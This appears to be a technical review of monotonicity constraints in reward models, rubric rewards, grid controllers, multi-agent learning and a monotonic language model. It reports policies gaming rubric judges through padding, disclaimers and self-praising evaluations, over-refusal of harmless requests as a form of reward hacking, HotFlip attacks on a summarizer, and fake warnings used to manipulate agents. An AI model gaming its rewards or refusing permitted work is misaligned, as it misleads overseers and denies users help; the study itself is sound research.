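| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 32.6 → 72.0 | 48.5 → 54.3 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 66.5 → 83.3 | 79.2 → 75.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.8 → 78.2 | 44.9 → 52.4 |
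| BBH (reasoning) | 64.5 → 67.7 | 61.2 → 55.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.1 → 70.7 | 61.0 → 64.6 |
| GSM8K (math) | 83.9 → 82.5 | 74.8 → 77.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 72.3 → 70.7 | 54.5 → 57.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 77.2 → 74.7 | 72.5 → 60.7 |
| Average of these rows | 67.5 → 75.0 | 62.1 → 62.3 |

The paper reports averages of 62.83 and 55.68 for the models before training, but these don't match the rows of its own table. The reported averages imply gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, while the rows give about 7.5 and 0.2.

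TriviaQA and RACE account for 7.0 of the 7.5 points. The other six tests improved by an average of only 0.6 points. A model is unlikely to learn enough facts from 20,000 general prompts to more than double its trivia score, so a change in how it presents its answers probably explains much of that jump.

Duan and colleagues also trained policies with five other reward models or debiasing methods. For the first language model, BNRM had the highest average, at 75.0% against 68.6% for the next best. For the second, four of the five alternatives did better than BNRM, with averages of 62.6% to 63.9%.

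Another test used the reward models to select answers, without training a policy. For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model generated up to 405 answers, each reward model selected the one it scored highest, and a larger reward model scored the selection. As the number of answers grew, the standard model's selections scored lower than BNRM's. But the larger model was trained on the same collection of preferences as the models being tested, so it may share some of their biases.

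Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers, one from the trained Llama 3.1 model and one from the same model before training, without knowing which was which. One expert preferred the trained model 26 times and the original 21 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The other preferred the trained model 25 times and the original 10 times. Across both experts, the trained model won 51% of the comparisons, tied 18% and lost 31%. This suggests that training with BNRM improved the answers, but a standard reward model might have improved them as much, and the experts didn't see answers from a policy trained with one.

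### No test of the signs alone

None of these experiments shows how much the nonnegative signs contribute. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with factors and weights of either sign, keeping the sparsity, random draws and learning rate the same. The ReLU makes this harder because it both removes negative values and sets many factors to exactly zero.

The closest test in the appendix varies the strength of the penalty that pulls factors toward zero. With a penalty ten times weaker than usual, the smaller Gemma model still scored 72.7% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for standard training, so the penalty's usual strength doesn't explain the gain. The signs, the random draws, the extra layer and the higher learning rate remain possible explanations. Duan and colleagues also offer a theoretical bound on errors under new conditions, but it depends on sparsity and a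 property of the global weights, not on their signs.

### What the signs guarantee

BNRM's score is monotonic in the factors, but an unconstrained language model computes those factors, so the monotonicity guarantee doesn't cover changes to the text itself. Duan and colleagues present the lack of constraints as an advantage because it lets the language model represent preferences that are not monotonic.

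The signs also rule out very few scoring rules. Suppose a standard reward model computes

r = 2 × claims − 3 × errors

and no answer has more than 20 errors. BNRM can use the number of claims as one factor and 20 − errors as another:

r = 2 × claims + 3 × (20 − errors)

Every score is now 60 points higher, but only the differences between scores matter. The second factor stands for the absence of errors. This is the complemented-input loophole again, except that training can produce the negation without the builder supplying it. Any standard final layer can be rewritten this way as long as its inputs have known limits.

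The reverse problem occurs when a factor represents a fault, because its weight can't go below zero. Factor 343, which has one of the 20 largest weights in BNRM, was most active when a model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. GPT-5, which labeled the factors from examples, called it "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply". The examples included needless refusals as well as instructions for violence or crime. Factor 343 has a weight of 0.0302, slightly more than the 0.0289 for a factor that represents step-by-step instructions. BNRM can still rank answers correctly if good answers activate other factors more strongly, but an auditor who reads the weights will find that it adds points for bad replies. The instructions to GPT-5 included a warning that a weight alone doesn't show whether a factor is good or bad.

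Duan and colleagues argue that their design makes the factors unique up to order and scale, though uniqueness also depends on the data. They compared the main model with four others, trained with different random starts, a different language model or different data. They grouped the factors into seven families by meaning and looked for each family in the four other models. In four of these 28 comparisons, the family had no matching factor. In two of the other models, the same factor appeared under both "safety refusal" and "unsafe direct compliance", so its weight rewards two opposite behaviors.

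### Naming the objectives first

A reward model's developer can name the parts of the score before training instead of interpreting them afterwards. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts scores for 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt (Nadaf, 2026, *reward-lens*). Two answers to the same prompt get the same weights, so if no weight is negative, an answer that scores at least as well as another on every objective can't rank below it.

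The names make the score easier to discuss, but a language model computes the 19 numbers, and they may measure something other than what their names suggest. Nadaf compared answers that differed mainly in style. ArmoRM gave higher scores to more confident wording and heavier formatting, while the Skywork model gave both lower scores. There were only two pairs for each style, so this is weak evidence of a bias. On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 90.8% and the Skywork model 93.1%, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the named objectives.

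### Rubrics and negative points

Rubrics replace the learned objectives with a list of written criteria for each prompt. Another language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) described this kind of reward, and developers now use it where no program can check the answer, as in medical advice.

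Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 for mentioning rest, and subtracts 4 for recommending an unnecessary scan. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) turns each negative criterion into credit for avoiding the fault, then divides the points earned by the total of all points, here 12. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead subtracts the negative points, divides by the positive total, here 8, and sets any negative result to zero.

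| What the answer contains | Credit for avoiding the fault | Subtraction with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0 |
| Rest | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Rest and scan | 0.25 | 0 |
| Scan | 0 | 0 |
| Ambulance and scan | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The first formula takes 1 minus the judge's verdict as an input, so all of its weights are positive. Apart from the floor, the two formulas differ only by an added constant and a scale factor. Both papers train with GRPO, which removes those two differences, so the floor is the only difference that affects training. The floor gives a blank answer the same reward as one that recommends the scan.

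Both formulas are monotonic in the verdicts, because meeting a desirable criterion or avoiding a fault never lowers the reward. A policy can still game them by fooling the judge or by meeting criteria in ways that make the answer worse. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by He and others that models wrote long evaluations of their own work to convince the judge.

### Fooling the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked these credits, and the researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

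With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. The most common mistake, in about a third of all cases, was to give credit for a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. In about a fifth of cases, the answer was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion.

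Training with a stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. The three large models compared the resulting policy's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

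Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics are partly responsible. About 90% of the points were for including something, and fewer than 9% were for being correct or avoiding a fault. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault-avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. No criterion in their data had a negative weight, so rules against faults had to be written as criteria with positive weights. The imbalance is understandable because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead. Some criteria are also very easy to meet. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion for advising the user to consult a healthcare provider, which a policy can meet by adding a standard disclaimer to every answer.

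### Buying back a missed criterion

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces much of the damage to the weighted sum. In the chest pain rubric, an answer that mentions rest but not the ambulance loses 5 points. If the rubric also gave one point for each of six other tips, the answer could include them all and gain 6 points, more than it lost. Training favors the tips because they are easy to add, while telling the user to call an ambulance requires medical judgment.

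The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. Its score on the kind of rubric used for training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to see a doctor.

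The effect was visible before training. Editing an answer to name a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three criteria and the policy meets each of the first two half the time, independently. Meeting the third then earns the group's points only a quarter of the time, so an easy tip by itself adds little to the expected score. Each group also has a failure clause, such as one against delaying urgent care, and an answer that violates it loses the group's points even if it meets all the criteria.

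| Reward | Training-style rubric | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, and shortening the answers recovered almost none. Like the weighted sum, the grouped reward is monotonic, since meeting another criterion can't lower it. The two rewards differ in how they rank answers that each meet criteria the other misses, which monotonicity doesn't determine. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so a policy can make up for missing one group by meeting others. The trained policy's answers are still worse than the original model's by the physicians' criteria.

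Other defenses change the rubric during or before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so that the policy doesn't keep optimizing the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

### Scorecards with positive and negative entries

An auditor can also break a score into parts without restricting their signs. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, do this for a language model that has already been trained, even if its reward model isn't available. They train a new reward network to compare five answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the model before training, and give the trained model's answer the highest score. In tests where the original reward model was known, the reconstructed scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones.

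A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then expresses the numbers just before the final layer as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. The features are never negative, as in BNRM, but their weights can be, so a fault can appear as a deduction from the score.

Beigi and colleagues need about 100 to 500 known examples of reward hacking to find the features involved in it. They flag features that raise the reward on these examples by far more than usual, then use the total contribution of the flagged features as a detector. The table gives the AUC of this detector, the original reward, and a simple rule, such as length, for telling hacked answers from normal ones.

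| Type of reward hacking | Original reward | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial flawed reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the share of alarms that are correct across different thresholds, was 0.78 to 0.84. The abstract gives a precision above 90%, but this figure isn't in any of the tables. For long answers, the flagged features included elaboration, repetition and needless caveats. Further training that penalized flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

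The method needs examples of each kind of hacking, so it may miss kinds nobody has noticed. BNRM needs no such examples, but it can't flag a factor by the sign of its contribution, because every active factor adds to the score.

Nadaf's *reward-lens* is a software library that analyzes ordinary reward models. Because the final layer of these models is a weighted sum, the library can split a score exactly into positive and negative contributions from each part of the network. The two 8-billion-parameter models in the study, Skywork and ArmoRM, each have 64 parts. Nadaf then tested whether the parts with the largest contributions also had the largest effect on the score when their activity was changed. The test used one pair of answers for each quality, such as helpfulness or safety. Nadaf replaced each part's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one and measured how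 much the score changed.

The two rankings did not agree. Their correlation averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In one Skywork example, a part of the last layer contributed the most to the score, 5.6 points, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of a part of the first layer changed the score by 30 points, because all later layers build on it. With only three pairs per model, the exact correlations are uncertain, but the results show that a complete breakdown of a score can mislead an auditor about what would change it. BNRM's factors feed directly into the final sum, so their weights give the effect of changing them.

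The library also includes ready-made bias tests, but each uses only one to three pairs, so they don't provide a detection rate to compare with that of IR³. Another tool finds an internal direction for a concept and measures how the score responds when the model's activity moves along it. In Skywork, moving toward either "confidence" or "hedging" raised the score. Moving toward "agreement" raised it most, even though the model strongly penalized flattering answers in the two text pairs that tested for them. An internal feature can therefore affect the score in the opposite direction from the behavior it is named after.

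## Agent policies, controllers and language models

A constraint on a reward model affects a policy only through training, but builders can also constrain the policy itself. This has worked best in electricity grids, where each controller takes a single number as input and engineers know in which direction it should act.

### Keeping a power grid stable

Every alternating-current grid has a nominal frequency, which is 60 hertz in North America. When consumers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Batteries and solar panels can help correct this because they connect to the grid through inverters, which can change their output very quickly. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) trains a small neural network to control each inverter. The network reads ω, the local frequency minus the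 nominal frequency, and outputs u(ω), the amount by which the inverter should cut its power. If u(ω) is negative, the inverter should add power.

For a single generator with supply and demand in balance, the frequency follows

M × (rate of change of ω) = −Dω − u(ω)

where M is the generator's inertia and D its natural damping, both positive. The proof that ω returns to zero uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that measures how far a system is from rest and keeps falling until the system gets there. Here that quantity is ½Mω², and it changes at the rate

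−Dω² − ω × u(ω)

If u is monotonic and u(0) = 0, then u(ω) never has the opposite sign to ω, so the second term is never positive, and the quantity falls whenever ω isn't zero.

So far, u only needs the right sign. It has to be monotonic because supply and demand rarely balance exactly. The grid then settles at some other deviation ω*, and the second term becomes

−(ω − ω*) × (u(ω) − u(ω*))

Nobody knows ω* in advance. Monotonic functions u are the only ones that keep this term from being positive for every possible ω*.

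Cui and colleagues extend the argument to a network of generators and lines. They prove that monotonic controllers return the grid to its resting point from any state in which the voltage phases at the two ends of every line differ by less than 90 degrees. The proof doesn't depend on the layout of the grid or on the values of M and D, so it still holds after the controllers are retrained. It assumes a simplified grid whose lines lose no power.

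Their networks are monotonic even though some weights are negative. Each network is a sum of ReLUs that switch on one after another as the frequency moves away from nominal. With weights of 3, −2 and 1, for example, the slope is first 3, then 1, then 2. The constraint keeps these running sums from going negative, so an auditor has to check the sums instead of the signs of individual weights.

In simulations of a grid with ten generators, the researchers also trained controllers without the constraint. The loss minimized in training levelled off for these controllers too, so they seemed finished. But training had covered only a limited number of starting points, and in use they made the frequency oscillate wildly. The monotonic controllers were stable, as the constraint guarantees, and their average loss was 11% lower than that of the best straight-line controllers, the conventional choice.

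*Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (Shi, Qu and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for voltage. Its controllers do nothing while the local voltage is within its permitted range. Outside that range, they must push the voltage back harder the further it strays. On a linear approximation of the grid, any such controllers eventually bring every voltage back into range. The controllers don't need to communicate or know the properties of the lines. In simulations, they reduced costs by more than 30% compared with a common linear controller, and voltages took about a third less time to recover.

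That proof assumes that the controllers act continuously. Real controllers act at intervals, so a monotonic controller can overshoot. Suppose the voltage is 1 unit too high and each correction is c times the current deviation, so that every step multiplies the deviation by 1 − c. With c = 0.5, the deviation goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. With c = 3, the controller is still monotonic, but it destabilizes the grid because the deviation goes from 1 to −2 to 4 to −8.

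*Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) adds a limit on the policy's steepness that depends on the time between actions. Its controllers still cost about 27% less than linear ones. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) also relies on slope limits, the simplest of which depends on the electrical properties of the lines. A builder who wants a guarantee at realistic speeds therefore needs to know something about the grid.

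The frequency controllers above can let the grid settle slightly away from its nominal frequency. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) corrects this by making the controller respond to deviations accumulated over time, and again requires an increasing function that passes through zero. *Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems* (2022) uses monotonic functions in controllers that combine current and accumulated deviations.

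### Proving safety from a few corners

A stable system eventually settles down, but it may pass through dangerous states on the way. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour prove that a system never enters a dangerous state. They treat its equations as unknown and use only a simulator that computes the next state from the current one.

Suppose a road has two segments with traffic densities x and y, each between 0 and 50. The simulator happens to compute

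next x = 0.4x + 0.1y + 10

next y = 0.1x + 0.4y + 10

Both densities start at 5 or less, and the road is unsafe if either exceeds 40. The method relies on two properties of this system. Its dynamics are monotonic, so heavier traffic now never leads to lighter traffic at the next step, and its unsafe set is closed upward, so adding traffic to an unsafe state never makes it safe.

The proof needs a certificate, a function B of the state that stays on one side of a threshold. We can use the larger of the two densities as B, with a threshold of 29. The certificate has to meet three conditions:

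- B is at most 29 in every starting state.
- B is above 29 in every unsafe state.
- If B is at most 29 now, it is at most 29 at the next step.

If all three conditions hold, B starts below the threshold and can never cross it, so the road never becomes unsafe. The first two are easy to check here, since B is at most 5 at the start and above 40 in every unsafe state.

Checking the third condition state by state would take infinitely many queries, but with monotonicity, one is enough. The box of states in which both densities are at most 30 has its top corner at (30, 30), and the simulator moves from there to (25, 25). Every other state in the box is at most as high as that corner, so its next state is at most as high as (25, 25), and B is at most 25 after the move. Outside the box, B is already above 29 and the condition doesn't apply, so this one query proves that the road stays safe forever.

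The paper also proves that every safe monotonic system with an upward-closed unsafe set has a monotonic certificate, so considering only monotonic certificates rules out no safe system of this kind. To construct one, we can collect every state the system can reach and every state below one of those. The system can't leave this collection because its dynamics are monotonic. The collection contains no unsafe state, because any reachable state above an unsafe state would also be unsafe. A function that is low inside the collection and high outside it is therefore a monotonic certificate.

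In practice, the certificate is a neural network that is monotonic by construction. The program divides the states into boxes and penalizes the network for each failed check at a corner. When the total penalty reaches zero, the proof is complete. If it doesn't, the program can refine the boxes or look several steps ahead, requiring only that B stay below the threshold after it has been there for K steps in a row. For one two-segment traffic model, a one-step certificate needed 103,000 boxes, while one with K = 100 needed four.

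| Test system | Dimensions | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting populations | 2 | 9 | 5 seconds |
| Interacting populations | 100 | 107 | 10 seconds |
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Ribosome flow (protein production in cells) | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |
| Coupled oscillators | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

The researchers compared this method with two earlier ones, one that searches for counterexamples and one that relies on slope limits. Both certified the populations in two dimensions, the second using a million samples. In three dimensions, neither finished within 12 hours, and with 50 or more dimensions the second ran out of memory. But neither earlier method assumes that the system is monotonic, so both solve a harder problem.

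In the population and oscillator rows, the number of samples is always seven more than the number of dimensions. This makes sense because an unsafe set of the form "any segment above 40" needs a separate box for each segment. The paper proves that the number of queries grows at most linearly when the number of boxes is fixed, so the proof doesn't strictly cover these unsafe sets, although the counts did grow linearly.

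The choice of network also mattered. Max-Monotone Networks produced a certificate for the 1,000-segment road and for a system of 2,000 populations, while neither a network with nonnegative weights nor Sill's min-max design produced one within 12 hours. One branch of a Max-Monotone Network receives only the largest input, which suits these tests particularly well because every system in them becomes unsafe when any one quantity exceeds a limit. This branch alone would be enough for the two-segment example.

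The guarantee requires a simulator that accepts any state and input as a query, including rare ones, and it covers the real system only as far as the simulator matches it. The builder must already know that the system is monotonic, since a few queries can't establish that. The unsafe set must also be closed upward, which excludes a voltage that can be dangerously low as well as dangerously high.

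The method can train a controller together with the certificate, but this has limited use. To keep the whole system monotonic, the controller's output must rise with the state, whereas the output of useful controllers often falls as the state rises, as it does when the voltage controllers bring down a high voltage. Also, because a higher input never lowers the next state in these systems, always choosing the lowest permitted input is at least as safe as any other policy.

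The largest test, with 13,659 oscillators, was of this kind. Its wiring came from a power-grid test case, but its dynamics were a simple model in which each oscillator's phase moves toward those of its neighbors. The control problem was easy because the largest phase can never rise if the controller always chooses the lowest input, which is negative. The test is still good evidence that the method can handle thousands of dimensions.

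Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour argue that monotonicity is a mild assumption because any system can become part of a larger monotonic one. The construction separates influences that raise a quantity from those that lower it. It resembles complemented inputs and can likewise make the corner checks loose, because a corner may combine values that never occur together.

### Teams that choose separately

In teams of agents, monotonicity instead makes decisions manageable. Ten robots that each choose among five actions have 9,765,625 possible joint actions, too many to compare at every step. QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this comparison.

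In QMIX, each agent has a network that estimates the values of its own actions from what it can observe. During training, a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate for the whole team. Its weights cannot be negative, so a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's estimate. Each agent can therefore pick its own highest-valued action, and together these choices maximize the team's estimate. For ten robots with five actions each, this takes 50 values instead of almost ten million. The constraint is partial because it applies only to the agents' values, and the weights may depend on the overall situation in any way.

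But some teams need to coordinate in ways that this form can't represent. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C and share the following reward:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

No monotonic combination of the agents' values can fit the table, in which the best joint action is for both to choose A. If agent 1 values A at least as highly as B, the team's estimate for (A, B) must be at least its estimate for (B, B), but the true rewards are −12 and 0. If agent 1 values B at least as highly as A, the estimate for (B, A) must be at least the estimate for (A, A), but the true rewards are −12 and 8.

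There are two natural compromises. If both agents rank A highest, the best fit gives 8 to (A, A) and −6 to every other pair, with a total squared error of 288. If both rank A lowest, the best fit gives −8 to every pair that includes A and 0 to the rest, with an error of 320. The first fit is slightly better when all nine pairs occur equally often, and it leads to the right choice.

However, training tends toward the second fit. While the other agent acts at random, choosing A earns an average of (8 − 12 − 12)/3, or about −5.3, and choosing B or C earns an average of −4. Each agent at first learns that A is the worst action and tries it less often. Once both choose A less than about 32% of the time, the second fit also has the smaller average error. The agents settle on B or C and receive 0 instead of 8.

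Later methods repair this. QTRAN (2019) learns an unrestricted value for the team and trains the agents' own values so that their separate choices match the team's best joint action. Weighted QMIX (2020) keeps the monotonic form but gives more weight to errors on promising joint actions, which favors the first fit. QPLEX (2020) lets the positive weights depend on the agents' actions, so it can fit this table exactly.

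QMIX's monotonicity constraint doesn't make an individual agent more predictable. The team's estimated value is monotonic in the agents' individual values, but those values can depend on an agent's observations in any way. Someone who knows that a robot uses QMIX still can't tell whether seeing a closer obstacle will make it slow down.

### A language model with monotonic layers

Cooper and colleagues tried to build monotonicity into a language model. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between words, and feed-forward layers then process the numbers representing each word separately. Cooper and colleagues constrain only the feed-forward layers. They reason that words such as "not" must be able to reverse a meaning, and that attention can do this openly by linking "not" to the words it affects. In their view,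 the feed-forward layers should then only refine the result.

The constraint applies along chosen directions in the model's internal numbers, which are meant to represent meanings such as severity. If h is the list of numbers for a word, a constrained layer computes

F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah)

The table A measures h along the chosen directions, g is a network with nonnegative weights, and A⁺ converts g's output back into the model's own numbers. If one word's list scores at least as high as another's along every chosen direction before the layer, it also does so after the layer. Builders can find such directions by training simple classifiers on pairs of prompts, one stronger than the other. The guarantee is only as meaningful as these directions, and the paper doesn't list the ones it used.

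The experiment used T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, roughly 40% of them in the feed-forward layers. Cooper and colleagues trained two copies to summarize texts, one with the constraint and one without. They then attacked both with HotFlip, which uses gradients to find the five words that most affect the model's error and replaces them with words that should increase it.

| Model | Validation loss | ROUGE-L | Successful attacks | Average rise in loss |
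|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no further training | – | 26.6 | 69% | 0.42 |
| Trained without the constraint | 2.21 | 25.0 | 63% | 0.35 |
| Trained with the constraint | 2.54 | 24.2 | 19% | 0.14 |

Loss measures how poorly the model predicts the reference summaries, so lower is better. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. The difference of 0.8 points between the two trained models is small compared with the uncertainty from testing on only 200 news articles, but the model with the lower loss also scored higher. On a second set of articles, the scores were 13.3 without the constraint and 12.9 with it.

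An attack counts as successful if it raises the loss by more than 10%. This slightly favors the constrained model, since its loss starts higher and has to rise further. But that explains only a small part of the difference, because the average rise in loss also fell by more than half. Repeating the attack on the same trained models with two other random seeds gave identical results, but a second training run might turn out differently.

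The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights' signs, because the constrained layers also differ in other ways. Their structure lets them change the numbers that represent a word only along the chosen directions, and they have almost no effect when training starts. A model whose feed-forward layers do less may be harder to attack, whatever the signs of its weights. To test this, researchers would have to train the same layers with weights of either sign.

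It is also unclear whether the constraint makes the model less vulnerable or only harder for HotFlip to attack. Cooper and colleagues suggest that some units in the constrained layers reach the flat part of their activation and stay there as their inputs rise. Units in the flat part pass on almost no gradient, which HotFlip needs to choose its word changes. This explanation requires an activation that levels off for large inputs, so it would not apply to ReLU. If it is correct, there may still be harmful word changes that HotFlip fails to find.

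Kouzemtchenko's distilled malware detectors had this weakness. They resisted direct attacks but not files made to fool another network. One could test for it here by finding word changes that work against the unconstrained model and trying them on the constrained one, or by searching for changes without gradients. The paper reports neither test for HotFlip. It does report an attack that adds the same short phrase to every text, but this raised the loss by less than 1% in all three models, too little to distinguish the models.

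The low success rate of 19% doesn't show resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. The paper presents its results as progress against jailbreaks, but it measures only the quality of summaries, and a small summarizer has no refusals to get around.

The model as a whole is also not monotonic, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. Attention divides a fixed total among the words, so more attention to one means less to others. Transformers also rescale each word's numbers between layers, and this alone can reverse an effect. For example, scaling the list (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Raising the 4 to 7.2 before scaling gives about (0.38, 0.92), so the first scaled number falls even though neither original number decreased.

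### What a general agent could be monotonic in

A frequency controller's input and output are single numbers, so each has an obvious order. A general-purpose agent reads documents and messages, and its actions include writing a reply, running a program and refusing a request, none of which have an obvious order. Before a builder can make the agent's policy monotonic, someone has to decide which situations and which actions count as higher than others.

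Cooper and colleagues suggest a few such orders. One is that describing a situation as riskier should never make a model's response more permissive. This seems reasonable for most requests, but consider an assistant that someone asks for help with a friend who has taken sleeping pills:

| Situation described | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| One pill, sleeping normally | Give general information |
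| Ten pills, hard to wake | Tell the user to call an ambulance and not to attempt treatment |
| Not breathing, ambulance 20 minutes away | Give step-by-step instructions for resuscitation |

The stated risk rises in each row. If "permissive" means willing to give medical instructions, the assistant should become less permissive from the first row to the second and more permissive from the second to the third. A hard constraint would make it withhold the instructions when they are needed most. The builder could instead define caution as urging the user to get professional help, which can rise in every row. But that rule does not determine whether to give the instructions, which is the difficult part of the decision.

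A better rule treats the risk of each action separately. Raising the stated risk of an action should never make the agent more likely to take it if the risks of the alternatives stay the same. In the third row, withholding instructions has become much more dangerous, so the rule lets the assistant give them. This resembles the rule for truthful auctions, where a higher bid never lowers the bidder's chance of winning.

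However, the improved rule settles fewer cases, because new information usually changes several risks at once. If the friend also has a neck injury, both resuscitation and waiting become riskier. The two situations are then incomparable, like the teacher's answers D and E, and the agent's decision depends on how it weighs one risk against the other.

People can also manipulate the stated risks. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can leave out the danger or invent a terrible consequence of refusing. Someone who wants to stop an agent from paying a legitimate bill can send it a message warning that the payment is fraudulent. An agent that follows the rule perfectly could be fooled by all of these. Monotonic malware detectors resist attackers who can only add to a file, but here an attacker can raise or lower any stated risk.

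The grid controllers' designers also had the advantage of equations for how the grid responds to each action. These matter because a controller that always pushes in the right direction can still make things worse by pushing too hard, as in the example with c = 3. An agent that reacts to warnings by canceling tasks might cause new problems, receive more warnings and cancel more tasks. Its policy would be monotonic at every step, but no comparable equations exist to show whether the cycle would end.

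Finally, the feature map that turns text into a risk for each action would itself be a language model without end-to-end constraints, so it might assign an action a lower risk when given a long, detailed warning than when given a short one.
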